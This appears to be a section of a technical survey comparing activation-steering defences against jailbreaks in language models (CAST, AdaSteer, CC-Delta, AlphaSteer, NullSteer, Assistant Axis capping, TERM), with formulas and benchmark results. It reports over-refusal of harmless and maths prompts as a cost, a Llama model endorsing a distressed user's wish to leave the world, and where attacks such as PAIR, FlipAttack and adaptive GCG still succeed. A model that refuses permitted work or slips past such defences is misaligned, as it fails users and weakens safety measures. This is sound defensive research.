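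Ball and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks weaken the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. To measure that signal, they built a harmfulness vector by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless questions from its average on similarly worded harmful ones. In most models, jailbroken requests had a lower cosine similarity to this vector than the same requests without the jailbreak.

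They then removed the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector and repeated the steering test (last column of the table). In Vicuna 13B, average attack success rose from 2.3% to 48.0%, which means that much of the protection had come from restoring the harmfulness signal. But attack success did not return to 100%, and in MPT 7B it hardly changed, so the jailbreaks must do more than weaken that signal. The jailbreaks that weakened it most were also not the most successful.

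Zheng and colleagues tested only plainly worded requests, and their models could already tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones. Ball and colleagues' results suggest that a jailbreak's disguise weakens this ability, but the evidence is not conclusive. They built their harmfulness vector in much the same way as Arditi and colleagues built the refusal direction, and adding the vector also makes models refuse harmless questions. A jailbreak that lowers this signal might therefore be obscuring the harm, or it might only be making refusal less likely.

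Subtracting a jailbreak vector as a defence has the same basic limitation as adding a refusal direction, because it also shifts harmless prompts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell by up to 2.8 percentage points for the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 for the Llama models and 16 for Qwen. MMLU does not measure needless refusals of sensitive questions, and Ball and colleagues left other benchmarks to future work.

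### Why some behaviours resist a single push

Refusal responds strongly to a fixed vector, but many other behaviours do not. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, mostly personality traits and attitudes. Each test question had two answers, one of which showed the behaviour. Braun computed a vector for each behaviour from 250 pairs of prompts, then tested on 500 new questions whether adding the vector made the answer showing the behaviour more probable relative to the other.

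On average, the vector made the matching answer more probable, but for about a third of the questions it made that answer less probable. This share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour.

Braun traced the failures to disagreement among the training pairs. Each pair gives a difference between two activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If one prompt needs a push of +3 along some direction to show the behaviour and another needs −2, the average is +0.5, which is too weak for the first and points the wrong way for the second. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, the individual differences were typically about twice as long as their average. For the hardest, they were more than four times as long, because much of each difference cancelled out in the averaging.

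Overlap between the activations for matching and non-matching answers is a related warning sign. Braun projected the activations onto the line through the two group averages, which is the direction in which the steering vector pushes. The two groups were clearly separate for behaviours that were easy to steer, but for the hard ones they overlapped, so no single shift could move most of one group to where the other was. A developer can check both measures before steering, because they come from the training activations.

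Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven prompt formats, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but no format was consistently best. A behaviour that was hard to steer with one format was usually hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that adding a constant vector is too simple for these behaviours, because different prompts need different changes.

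## Steering only the prompts that look harmful

Steering with a fixed refusal direction shifts the model's activations equally on every prompt, so a strength that stops most jailbreaks also makes the model refuse or mishandle ordinary requests. To avoid this, researchers have tried steering only on suspicious prompts, removing unwanted parts of the steering vector, and computing a different shift for each prompt.

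### Switching the steering on and off

Conditional steering adds the refusal direction only if a test on the activations marks the prompt as harmful. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, proposed a method of this kind called CAST. Besides the refusal direction v, it needs a condition vector c, which helps to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. At a chosen layer, the developer's code takes the part of the activation h that lies along c and computes its cosine similarity s with h itself. The steering formula becomes

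h′ = h + f(s)αv

where f(s) is 1 on one side of a threshold and 0 on the other. Suppose c is (1, 0) and the rule is to steer when the similarity is above 0.5. For the activation (3, 4), the part along c is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6, so the code adds the refusal direction. For (1, 4) the similarity is only 0.24, and the code changes nothing.

To build the condition vector, Lee and colleagues had a language model write 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories. They paired each of the 4,050 prompts with an ordinary instruction from the public Alpaca dataset and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt. The condition vector is the direction in which these averages vary most. They then tried different layers and thresholds, steering either above or below the threshold, and kept the combination that best separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones. For Hermes 2 Pro,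 an open model with little safety training, the best combination was to check layer 7 and steer when the similarity was below 0.048.

They tested CAST on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new Alpaca instructions. Each cell gives the share of prompts the model refused, first without steering and then with CAST.

| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
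| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without steering refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. CAST therefore made three weakly protected models refuse at least as selectively as one with much more safety training. But the test was easy, because the harmful prompts were plainly worded requests rather than jailbreaks, and the harmless ones came from the same collection as the training examples.

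A developer can also combine several condition vectors, for example to refuse both hate speech and requests for legal advice. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except one subject, which could suit a health assistant. This works best when the permitted subject is very different from the others.

### Why CAST failed at mathematics

Sheng and colleagues tested CAST against seven kinds of jailbreak. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced average attack success from 79.4% to 32.7%, and the model still complied with 93.6% of the safe XSTest prompts. But with CAST, the model scored zero on both GSM8K and MATH500, as did the other two models they tried.

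To find out why, they computed the similarity score for the mathematics problems in Llama-3.1-8B. CAST steers that model when the score is below the threshold, and most of the problems scored below it, so the model refused to solve them.

The condition vector's training data probably explain this failure. The search looked for a threshold that separated harmful prompts from everyday instructions, and a page of algebra may resemble neither. A rule that steers on low similarity is especially risky because two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles, so an unfamiliar prompt can score near zero just by being unrelated to the condition vector. Adding more mathematics problems to the harmless examples might fix this failure, but another unfamiliar kind of request could cause the same one.

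Because steering is either on or off, a harmless prompt misclassified as harmful is steered at full strength. On AlpacaEval, which contains mostly ordinary instructions, Qwen's win rate with CAST was only 26.9%, where 50% would mean no loss. When a user asked for the rules of kickball so that other players couldn't take advantage of them, the steered model replied that the user had misunderstood the phrase "take advantage of you".

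### Refining the vector

Jailbreak Antidote and Surgical, the two milder methods from the previous section, have no switch and steer every prompt.

*Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses principal component analysis to find a direction associated with safety, then applies it to only some of the numbers in each activation. *Surgical* starts from a vector for needless refusals and removes the part that lies along the direction for justified refusals. If the needless-refusal vector were (2, 1) and justified refusals lay along (1, 0), the remainder would be (0, 1). A developer can use this remainder to correct the steering without weakening justified refusals.

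Neither refinement worked well on Qwen2.5-7B. With Jailbreak Antidote, average attack success was still 52.9%, and the GSM8K score fell from 96% to 78%. Surgical reduced attack success to 19.7%, but the model complied with only 72.0% of the safe XSTest prompts and solved 66% of the GSM8K problems. A two-dimensional plot by Sheng and colleagues shows that Surgical clearly moved the activations of harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.

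The damage includes irrelevant answers as well as overly cautious ones. When asked to summarise the plot of *Breaking Bad*, Llama with Jailbreak Antidote listed influential books of the twentieth century. Qwen answered the kickball question with code for querying a database.

### Adjusting the strength

Some jailbreaks need a stronger push than others. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, set the strength separately for each prompt, using its position along two directions. Both directions start from μ, the average activation of harmful prompts that the model answers:

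r = μ_refused harmful − μ

g = μ_answered harmless − μ

The refusal direction r is of the same kind that Sheng and colleagues use. The other direction, g, compares harmless and harmful prompts that the model answers, so it should reflect harm and not the decision to refuse. A prompt's position along each direction is

p_r = (h − μ) · r and p_g = (h − μ) · g

To see how much steering a prompt needs, Zhao and colleagues took harmful prompts that the model answered and increased the strength until it refused. Prompts further from refusal needed more strength, and the relationship was almost a straight line. They therefore set

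α_r = w_r p_r + b_r

where w_r and b_r are fitted numbers. If the line were α_r = 1 − 0.5p_r, a prompt at position 0 would get a strength of 1 and a prompt at −2 would get a strength of 2.

This rule alone would also push harmless prompts that happen to lie far from refusal. AdaSteer therefore adds a push towards compliance, whose strength α_g depends in the same way on p_g. To fit it, Zhao and colleagues took harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused and measured how strong a push made it answer them. They then adjusted both lines using a small set of jailbreaks that they kept apart from the test data. The full formula is

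h′ = h + α_r r + α_g u, with u = r(r · g)

Since r · g is a single number, u lies along the same line as r. AdaSteer therefore moves every activation forwards or backwards along the refusal direction, using g only to set the distance. Its advantage over a switch is that it can make the model less likely than before to refuse a harmless prompt.

On seven kinds of jailbreak, AdaSteer reduced average attack success from 58.6% to 8.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 69.7% to 14.1% for Gemma-2-9B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate with AdaSteer was 8.1%. AlpacaEval win rates stayed between 48% and 50%. On two tests of harmless questions that sound dangerous, average compliance rose from 94.4% to 97.9% for Llama and from 86.3% to 92.8% for Gemma, but fell from 95.0% to 91.1% for Qwen. Zhao and colleagues did not report scores for mathematics, where CAST had failed.

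### Choosing features by what a jailbreak changes

A single direction in an activation often affects several behaviours, so steering one can disturb others. A sparse autoencoder is a network designed to separate these effects. It converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. It can also turn the list back into an approximate copy of the activation. For Llama-3.1-8B, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* uses a public autoencoder that turns each activation's 4,096 numbers into about 131,000 features. Its method, CC-Delta, steers only the features that jailbreaks consistently change.

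To find them, the developer runs the model on the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it. The method compares only the tokens of the request itself, since the rest of the text differs for obvious reasons. For each feature, it averages the activity over those tokens and computes

d = average without the jailbreak − average with the jailbreak

CC-Delta repeats this for 2,020 pairs. It discards features that change in more than 95% of the pairs, because these changes probably reflect the format of the jailbreak templates. A statistical test then selects features whose typical change is reliably above or below zero. CC-Delta ranks these by the size of the change relative to its variation, and the developer chooses how many to steer, often tens or hundreds. Steering adds each chosen feature's average value of d, multiplied by the steering strength, to undo what the jailbreak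 did.

CC-Delta chooses which features to change but applies the same change to every prompt, including harmless ones. The step that turns features back into an activation is linear apart from a constant, so adding fixed amounts to chosen features is the same as adding one fixed vector to the activation. The developer can compute that vector in advance instead of running the autoencoder on every token, which would make the steering calculation take 13 to 29 times as long. At run time, CC-Delta is therefore a more carefully built version of the jailbreak vectors that Ball and colleagues subtracted.

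The experiments compare CC-Delta with an ordinary vector computed from the same pairs but without the autoencoder. Two automatic judges scored the harmfulness of each answer. The table gives their average on a scale from 0 to 100, whereas the paper reports 100 minus this score. A partly harmful answer can receive an intermediate score, so these are not attack success rates. For each method, the researchers chose the safest setting that lowered knowledge, instruction following and fluency by no more than 10 points each. One group of columns covers 12 standard jailbreaks and the other covers PAIR, which adapts to the model under attack.

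| Model | 12 jailbreaks, no steering | Ordinary vector | CC-Delta | PAIR, no steering | Ordinary vector | CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 46.1 | 39.6 | 36.7 | 78.0 | 75.6 | 70.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.8 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 80.6 | 78.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5 | 32.6 | 25.9 | 82.7 | 81.7 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7 | 42.7 | 29.6 | 82.7 | 78.9 | 63.6 |

CC-Delta did better on every model, though only barely on Gemma-2-9B under the standard jailbreaks. But with losses limited to 10 points, PAIR still produced mostly harmful answers. With losses of up to 25 points allowed, Llama's PAIR score fell to 33.3 with CC-Delta but stayed at 81.7 with the ordinary vector. At the strongest setting, Llama's score on the standard jailbreaks was below 1, but its fluency score was zero. As steering gets stronger, instruction-following usually declines before knowledge does.

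Both selection steps helped preserve the model's utility. Comparing whole prompts instead of matching tokens, or ranking features only by the size of their average change, reduced utility more for the same gain in safety. Without either step, the steering made the model safe but nearly useless.

The selected features also give some evidence about how jailbreaks work. In Llama, all 25 of the highest-ranked features were less active inside a jailbreak, and only six were active at all. This fits Ball and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks weaken a signal of harmfulness. But the individual features are hard to interpret. The top one responds to text about legal limits on speech, while automatic descriptions link others to music artists and healthy drinks.

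### AlphaSteer: a push that vanishes on harmless prompts

CAST asks whether a prompt is harmful and then applies a fixed push. AlphaSteer combines the two steps in one matrix, Δ:

h′ = h + αΔh

Multiplying an activation by Δ produces a steering vector for that activation. Sheng and colleagues want this vector to be zero for harmless prompts and equal to the refusal direction r for harmful ones.

They begin with the harmless prompts. Let H_b be a matrix whose columns are the activations of many harmless prompts, each taken at the last token. The requirement is

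ΔH_b = 0

which holds only if every row of Δ is at right angles to every harmless activation. The directions that are at right angles to all of them form the null space of H_b. To keep Δ within it, Sheng and colleagues write

Δ = WP

where P keeps the part of an activation that lies in the null space and deletes the rest. Since P deletes harmless activations completely, PH_b = 0, and therefore WPH_b = 0 for any matrix W. They can now choose W freely to deal with the harmful prompts.

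To compute P, they multiply H_b by its transpose and decompose the result:

H_b H_bᵀ = UΛUᵀ

The columns of U are directions at right angles to each other. The numbers on the diagonal of Λ, called eigenvalues, measure how far the harmless activations extend along each direction. An eigenvalue of zero means that they don't extend that way at all, so the direction belongs to the null space. If Û contains only the columns with zero eigenvalues, then

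P = ÛÛᵀ

This shortcut works because H_b H_bᵀ has the same null space as H_b. If xᵀH_b H_bᵀ = 0 for some vector x, then multiplying by x gives

xᵀH_b H_bᵀx = |H_bᵀx|² = 0

A vector of length zero contains only zeros, so xᵀH_b = 0. The reverse follows directly. The advantage of using H_b H_bᵀ is that its size doesn't depend on how many harmless prompts the developer collects. For Llama-3.1-8B, it has 4,096 rows and columns.

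For the harmful prompts, let H_m hold their activations and let R be a matrix with a copy of r in every column. Ideally, WPH_m would equal R. An exact match might depend on accidental details of the training prompts, so Sheng and colleagues look for a good approximation that keeps the entries of the matrix small. They choose W to minimise

‖WPH_m − R‖² + γ‖WP‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries and γ sets the penalty for large entries. This is regularised least squares. With X = PH_m, setting the derivative to zero gives

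(WX − R)Xᵀ + γWPPᵀ = 0

and solving for W gives

W = RXᵀ(XXᵀ + γPPᵀ)⁺

The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse because P has deleted some directions. The developer does this calculation once for each layer, without any gradual training. On Llama-3.1-8B, this took 90 seconds, while fine-tuning the model to refuse took 20 minutes with the same amount of data.

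### A two-dimensional example

Suppose harmless activations lie along (1, 0), a harmful prompt has the activation (1, 1), and the refusal direction is (−1, 2). The null space consists of the multiples of (0, 1), so P sets an activation's first number to zero and keeps the second. The harmful activation becomes (0, 1).

Without the penalty, W must turn (0, 1) into (−1, 2). The combined matrix Δ then turns any activation (x, y) into the push (−y, 2y). The table shows what happens at a steering strength of 1.

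| Prompt | Activation | Push | Steered activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, familiar | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Harmless, familiar | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Harmful | (1, 1) | (−1, 2) | (0, 3) |
| Harmless, unfamiliar | (1, 0.5) | (−0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) |

Steering leaves the activations of the familiar harmless prompts unchanged and adds the full refusal direction to those of the harmful prompt. It adds half as much to the unfamiliar harmless prompt, because half as much of that prompt's activation lies outside the harmless directions as for the harmful one. Whether this causes a refusal depends on the model. A penalty of γ = 0.25 would reduce every addition to four fifths of its size.

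The guarantee therefore covers only prompts that resemble the harmless training data. An unfamiliar harmless prompt isn't necessarily steered, because activations have thousands of dimensions and the least-squares solution has no effect along null-space directions that are absent from the harmful training prompts. But if the unfamiliar part of the prompt overlaps with what distinguishes harmful prompts, AlphaSteer, unlike CAST, steers it partially, in proportion to the overlap.

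The guarantee is also only approximate on real data, because harmless activations extend at least slightly in most directions, so few eigenvalues are exactly zero. Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest 60% as zero, which leaves about 1,600 of Llama's 4,096 directions protected. In tests on other harmless prompts, the protected directions contained between 95.9% and 99.3% of the activations' squared length, depending on the layer. The part of the activations outside those directions can still cause a small push.

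### What AlphaSteer achieved

Sheng and colleagues computed the null space from about 14,000 harmless prompts, including everyday instructions and mathematics problems, and fitted W on 2,000 harmful prompts. The training data included jailbreaks, but none of the seven kinds or the 100 harmful questions used in the test. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The utility score is the average of the four columns before it.

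| Method | Average attack success | Compliance with safe XSTest prompts | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K | MATH500 | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.4% | 97.2% | 50.0% | 96% | 67% | 77.6 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 52.9% | 89.2% | 32.4% | 78% | 56% | 63.9 |
| Surgical | 19.7% | 72.0% | 27.8% | 66% | 48% | 53.5 |
| CAST | 32.7% | 93.6% | 26.9% | 0% | 0% | 30.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 2.7% | 95.6% | 48.1% | 95% | 65% | 75.9 |

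AlphaSteer stopped nearly as many attacks as the fixed refusal vector did, and it scored only 1.7 points lower on utility than the model without steering. The most successful attack against it was PAIR, which worked on 12% of the questions.

Results for Gemma-2-9B were similar, with average attack success of about 2% and a utility score that fell from 63.8 to 62.4. Llama-3.1-8B lost no utility, but its average attack success was about 8%, mostly because the Cipher attack still worked on 37% of the questions. Sheng and colleagues also report good results for two smaller Llama models. They did not test models above 9 billion parameters or reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

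Activation steering is meant as a less compute-intensive alternative to fine-tuning. Llama fine-tuned on the same data to refuse harmful prompts still had an average attack success rate of 31.4%, and its utility score fell from 67.1 to 56.9. A more carefully designed training run might do better.

AlphaSteer also held up against an attacker who could see the steering. When Sheng and colleagues optimised GCG strings for 200 steps against Llama with AlphaSteer running, 4.5% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 20.5% for the fixed vector. This test used only one attack, run for a limited number of steps, and an attacker could design another to hide a harmful prompt among the protected directions.

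Protection can also depend sharply on the steering strength. FlipAttack disguises requests by rearranging their characters or words. One version succeeded against Llama every time at strengths up to 0.3, 98% of the time at 0.4, 51% at 0.45, and 1% at 0.5, the strength used in the main test. A developer who chose 0.4 after testing only easier attacks would have had almost no protection from this one.

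### How much harmless data AlphaSteer needs

AlphaSteer preserves the model's normal behaviour only on the kinds of harmless prompts its data cover, so a small or narrow collection can bring back over-refusal. When Sheng and colleagues used 3,000 harmless prompts instead of about 14,000, Llama's compliance with safe XSTest prompts fell from 91.2% to 58%, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 48.1% to 38.4%. Protection against jailbreaks hardly changed.

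Leaving out a whole subject did less damage. Without any mathematics problems in the harmless data, Llama still scored 84% on GSM8K, while Qwen's score fell from 95% to 91%. Other kinds of harmless text evidently covered most of the directions that mathematics problems use.

The developer must also decide how many directions count as null space. The table shows the effect for Llama.

| Share of directions treated as null space | Average attack success | Compliance with safe XSTest prompts | GSM8K |
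|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 92.8% | 81% |
| 60% | 8% | 91.2% | 84% |
| 90% | 2% | 88.4% | 78% |
| 99% | 1% | 78.0% | 33% |

Safety still trades off against usefulness, but much less than with a fixed vector. Going from 60% to 90% removed about three quarters of the remaining successful attacks and lowered Llama's XSTest compliance by about 3 points and its GSM8K score by 6.

Sheng and colleagues replaced the linear regression with a small neural network, which is more flexible. This stopped slightly more attacks but reduced XSTest compliance to 63.6%. They suspect that the network fitted the training prompts too closely.

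### The null-space method for models that see images

Vision-language models take images as well as text, so attackers can also get a model to comply with a harmful request by making small changes to an image's pixels. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the null-space approach to this problem. Its method, NullSteer, computes P and the refusal term as AlphaSteer does, but from activations for pairs of images and text.

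It also adds a term to the quantity that W minimises:

β‖WPH_m − V‖²

Each column of V is the change in a harmful prompt's activation when Zhu and colleagues hide the most influential parts of the image. They intend the term to suppress these harmful directions, but as written it is smallest when the push equals V, so it seems to encourage the harmful change. Removing the term raised attack success on one model only from 7.32% to 8.36%, so most of the protection came from the part that NullSteer shares with AlphaSteer.

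The main comparison was with ASTRA, an earlier method that adapts its steering to the input. The table gives attack success rates when the attacker may alter the image without limit.

| Model | No defence | ASTRA | NullSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 53.64% | 9.09% | 7.32% |
| Qwen2-VL | 76.36% | 15.45% | 13.25% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 53.64% | 12.43% | 10.25% |

NullSteer consistently outperformed ASTRA, but only by about two percentage points. Neither method noticeably increased over-refusal. XSTest scores were slightly higher with NullSteer than without a defence on all three models. On MM-Vet, a test of general skill with images, scores rose from 19.40 to 21.05 for MiniGPT-4 and fell from 32.62 to 31.20 for LLaVA.

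Attackers did better when they optimised their images against NullSteer. In one setting that limited pixel changes, attack success on MiniGPT-4 was 19.3% for these images and 13.58% for images prepared without regard to the defence. Without NullSteer, the rate was 49.1%.

Something other than the null-space constraint may have preserved these models' usefulness. Zhu and colleagues found that utility stopped improving at about eight harmless activations, whereas AlphaSteer lost much of its utility with 3,000. If that figure of eight is literal, the activations span at most eight of the thousands of directions in each model, so the constraint would leave almost all of the space open to steering. The harmless test prompts may have had little in common with the altered images used to fit W. If so, testing on a broader set of ordinary images could reveal damage that these benchmarks missed.

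## Limiting activations instead of adding a refusal vector

AlphaSteer, CAST and AdaSteer stop jailbreaks by moving activations along a refusal direction. Two defences from 2026 do not use a refusal direction. Activation capping keeps a model close to its usual character, and TERM shrinks or reverses the change that one layer makes to the residual stream.

### The Assistant Axis

A language model learns from its training text to write in the voices of many characters. Later training makes one of them, a helpful and harmless assistant, the default. Some jailbreaks tell the model to play a different character who would help with a harmful request. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations that measures how far a model has moved from its default character. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

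They drew up a list of 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost, with five different instructions for playing each one. Under each instruction the model answered the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model checked which answers fully adopted the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of those answers. They also collected and averaged 1,200 answers to the same questions without a role. The Assistant Axis is the difference

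v = μ_default − μ_roles

where μ_roles is the average across the roles. The calculation resembles the one for a refusal direction, but it compares ways of answering instead of kinds of request. Each layer has its own axis.

Lu and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the role averages alone. The direction in which the roles differed most had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis at each model's middle layer. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lay near the assistant's end, and roles such as ghost and bard lay near the other. Lu and colleagues did not build this distinction into the analysis, so the models themselves seem to represent how assistant-like a character is.

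### Steering towards the Assistant

Lu and colleagues tested the axis with 1,100 persona-based jailbreak prompts covering 44 kinds of harm. Each prompt tells the model to play a character with bad intentions and then asks that character a question. These attacks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers asked the questions without the character, 0.5% to 4.5% of the answers were harmful.

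They first tried ordinary steering, adding the axis to every token's activation at a middle layer. Harmful answers became much less common, but refusals increased only slightly, and only in some models, because the models mostly gave harmless answers instead. One prompt told Qwen to play a business owner who evades taxes and asked how to reduce overhead costs. Qwen recommended offshore shell companies without steering, but when steered it suggested negotiating better supplier contracts. Without the character, this is an everyday business question, so a useful answer is better than a refusal.

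### Setting a minimum

Constant steering also pushes on answers that are already in character. Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work, warns that this could harm the model's capabilities. Activation capping changes an activation only if its component along the axis is too low:

h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of the activation along the axis, and τ is the minimum. Suppose τ = 2. If the component is 0.5, the smaller of 0.5 − 2 and 0 is −1.5, so the code adds 1.5v and the component becomes 2. If the component is 3, the smaller of 3 − 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. Ordinary steering with a strength of 1.5 would have moved the two components to 2 and 4.5. Capping also leaves components at right angles to the axis unchanged.

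To choose τ, Lu and colleagues measured the component in 912,000 answers, some in the default character and some in other roles. They tried four percentiles of these values as the minimum. The 25th percentile best balanced safety and capability, and it was close to the average for the default character. Some default answers must fall below that average, so enforcing this minimum probably adjusts some ordinary text too, though usually not by much.

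Capping a single layer was not enough. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers (46 to 53) and 16 of Llama's 80 (56 to 71), all in the second half of each network.

### What capping achieved

With these settings, Qwen and Llama gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks. In Anthropic's summary, the reduction is roughly 50%. Either way, many attacks still worked. If between 65.3% and 88.5% of attacks succeed without the defence, about 26% to 35% still succeed after a 60% reduction.

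Lu and colleagues found that limiting activations did not noticeably lower the models' scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. But they chose the settings based on results from these same tests and jailbreaks, so the balance between capability and jailbreak resistance may be somewhat worse on new prompts.

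The researchers did not measure over-refusal or how well a capped model plays harmless roles. Capping is most likely to interfere with role-play, because the axis measures distance from the assistant and not whether a character is good or bad. When the researchers had models play a role and then asked a harmful question, angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers. A cap would pull both back toward the assistant. In one example, a capped Qwen still agreed to play an information broker involved in insider trading, but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

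Capping may also help where there is no attack. In simulated conversations, all three models drifted away from the assistant persona when a user confided emotional troubles or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, Llama recognised the distress and encouraged the user to seek contact with other people. A defence built to refuse harmful requests might miss such a case, because the user never makes one. But these are individual examples and do not show how often capping helps.

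The main limitation is that all 1,100 jailbreaks relied on a persona. Capping may do little against an encoded request or a machine-optimised string, since neither has to change the model's character. Later work has not yet filled this gap. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tests steering along the axis in nine languages, but it also uses a persona jailbreak, which the researchers chose because the axis should work against it. Lu and colleagues also left out reasoning models and switched off Qwen's option to reason before answering.

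### TERM: measuring how widely attention spreads

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *TERM* that different kinds of jailbreak produce activations in different regions, some of which overlap with those of harmless prompts, so a single safety direction might not suit them all. Their method intervenes by rescaling the model's own computation and uses the model's attention to decide how strongly to do so.

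At each token, an attention head assigns weights to the preceding tokens and to the current one. The weights add up to 1. TERM measures how evenly the head spreads them, using normalised entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

where p₁ to p_K are the weights on K tokens. With four tokens, equal weights of 0.25 give an entropy of 1, and putting all the weight on one token gives 0. Splitting the weight equally between two tokens gives 0.5.

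TERM averages this entropy over all the heads in one layer. It does so once for the last tokens of the prompt, which gives a baseline H_base, and then repeatedly for the most recent tokens as the model writes. The deviation at step t is

d_t = H_t − H_base − δ

where δ is a small margin. The baseline is necessary because some harmless prompts naturally lead to widely spread attention. TERM then divides d_t by the typical size of recent deviations and converts the result into a number η_t between 0 and 1. The conversion is steep, so η_t is usually close to one end or the other.

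Next, TERM accumulates these numbers over time and turns the total into a multiplier. With the settings that Dang and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B, the formulas are

C_t = 0.5C_{t−1} + 0.5η_t

ω_t = 1 − 9C_t, with a minimum of −1

TERM multiplies one layer's update to the residual stream by ω_t for the last few tokens. Suppose the activation entering that layer is (2, 1) and the update is (0.5, −1).

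| C_t | ω_t | Activation leaving the layer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (2.5, 0) | Normal update |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | (2.05, 0.9) | Update almost removed |
| 0.3 | −1 | (1.5, 2) | Update reversed |

Even with the accumulation, a jump in η_t from 0 to 1 raises C_t to 0.5 in one step, which is enough for a full reversal. When η_t returns to 0, C_t halves with each token, so the intervention takes several tokens to fade.

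### TERM against seven other defences

Dang and colleagues tested TERM on seven kinds of jailbreak and on XSTest and OKTest, two sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They compared it with five steering methods, including CAST and AdaSteer, and two methods that change how the model chooses its next token. AdaSteer was the strongest of these seven methods against jailbreaks on every model.

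| Model | Attack success, undefended | AdaSteer | TERM | Over-refusal, undefended | AdaSteer | TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 8.1% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% | 8.3% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 8.9% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.7% | 14.1% | 10.7% | 13.7% | 7.2% | 6.8% |

TERM had the lowest average attack success and the lowest over-refusal on all three models. The other six defences had much higher attack success, at 20% to 45% on Llama and 30% to 62% on Qwen.

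TERM slightly reduced performance in ordinary use. GSM8K scores fell from 86.9% to 84.2% for Llama and from 91.1% to 87.3% for Qwen, and hardly changed for Gemma. MMLU scores changed by less than one percentage point, and AlpacaEval win rates stayed between 48.8% and 51.9%. Llama generated 45.03 tokens per second with TERM, 94.3% of its normal speed.

TERM's results against AlphaSteer are more mixed. Across six shared kinds of jailbreak, attacks succeeded less often with TERM than with AlphaSteer on Llama (3.0% against 8.2%), about as often on Qwen (1.7% against 1.2%) and much more often on Gemma (10.8% against 0.7%). TERM refused fewer safe XSTest prompts on all three models. Dang and colleagues appear to have taken AlphaSteer's figures from its own paper, and the two studies report different results for some older defences.

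### Which parts of TERM matter

Dang and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and repeated the tests on Llama.

| Version | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 61.9% | 5.6% |
| Full TERM | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Without the prompt's baseline | 6.3% | 77.8% |
| Without accumulation | 6.0% | 83.4% |
| Without dividing by the typical deviation | 59.1% | 4.6% |
| Without reversing the update | 58.3% | 3.3% |

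Without the baseline or the accumulation, the model refuses most of these harmless prompts. Almost all the protection against attacks comes from reversal, which pushes the activation the opposite way. Without it, TERM can still shrink the update to zero, but this barely affects the attacks.

Where TERM intervenes matters just as much. It normally acts on Llama's 12th layer. When the researchers applied it to the last layer instead, the model refused 96.4% to 98.8% of the safe XSTest prompts. Changing the last 32 or more tokens, instead of the last 8, raised over-refusal from 1.2% to between 10.0% and 15.6%. The chosen settings gave the lowest XSTest over-refusal in these experiments, and XSTest is also part of the main test. If Dang and colleagues used these results to pick the settings, the main figures may be slightly too favourable.

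It is not clear why reversing a layer's update should make a model refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones. Dang and colleagues found that, on average, TERM moved activations for GCG attacks towards a refusal direction and activations for XSTest prompts away from it, but this does not explain why TERM affects the two differently.

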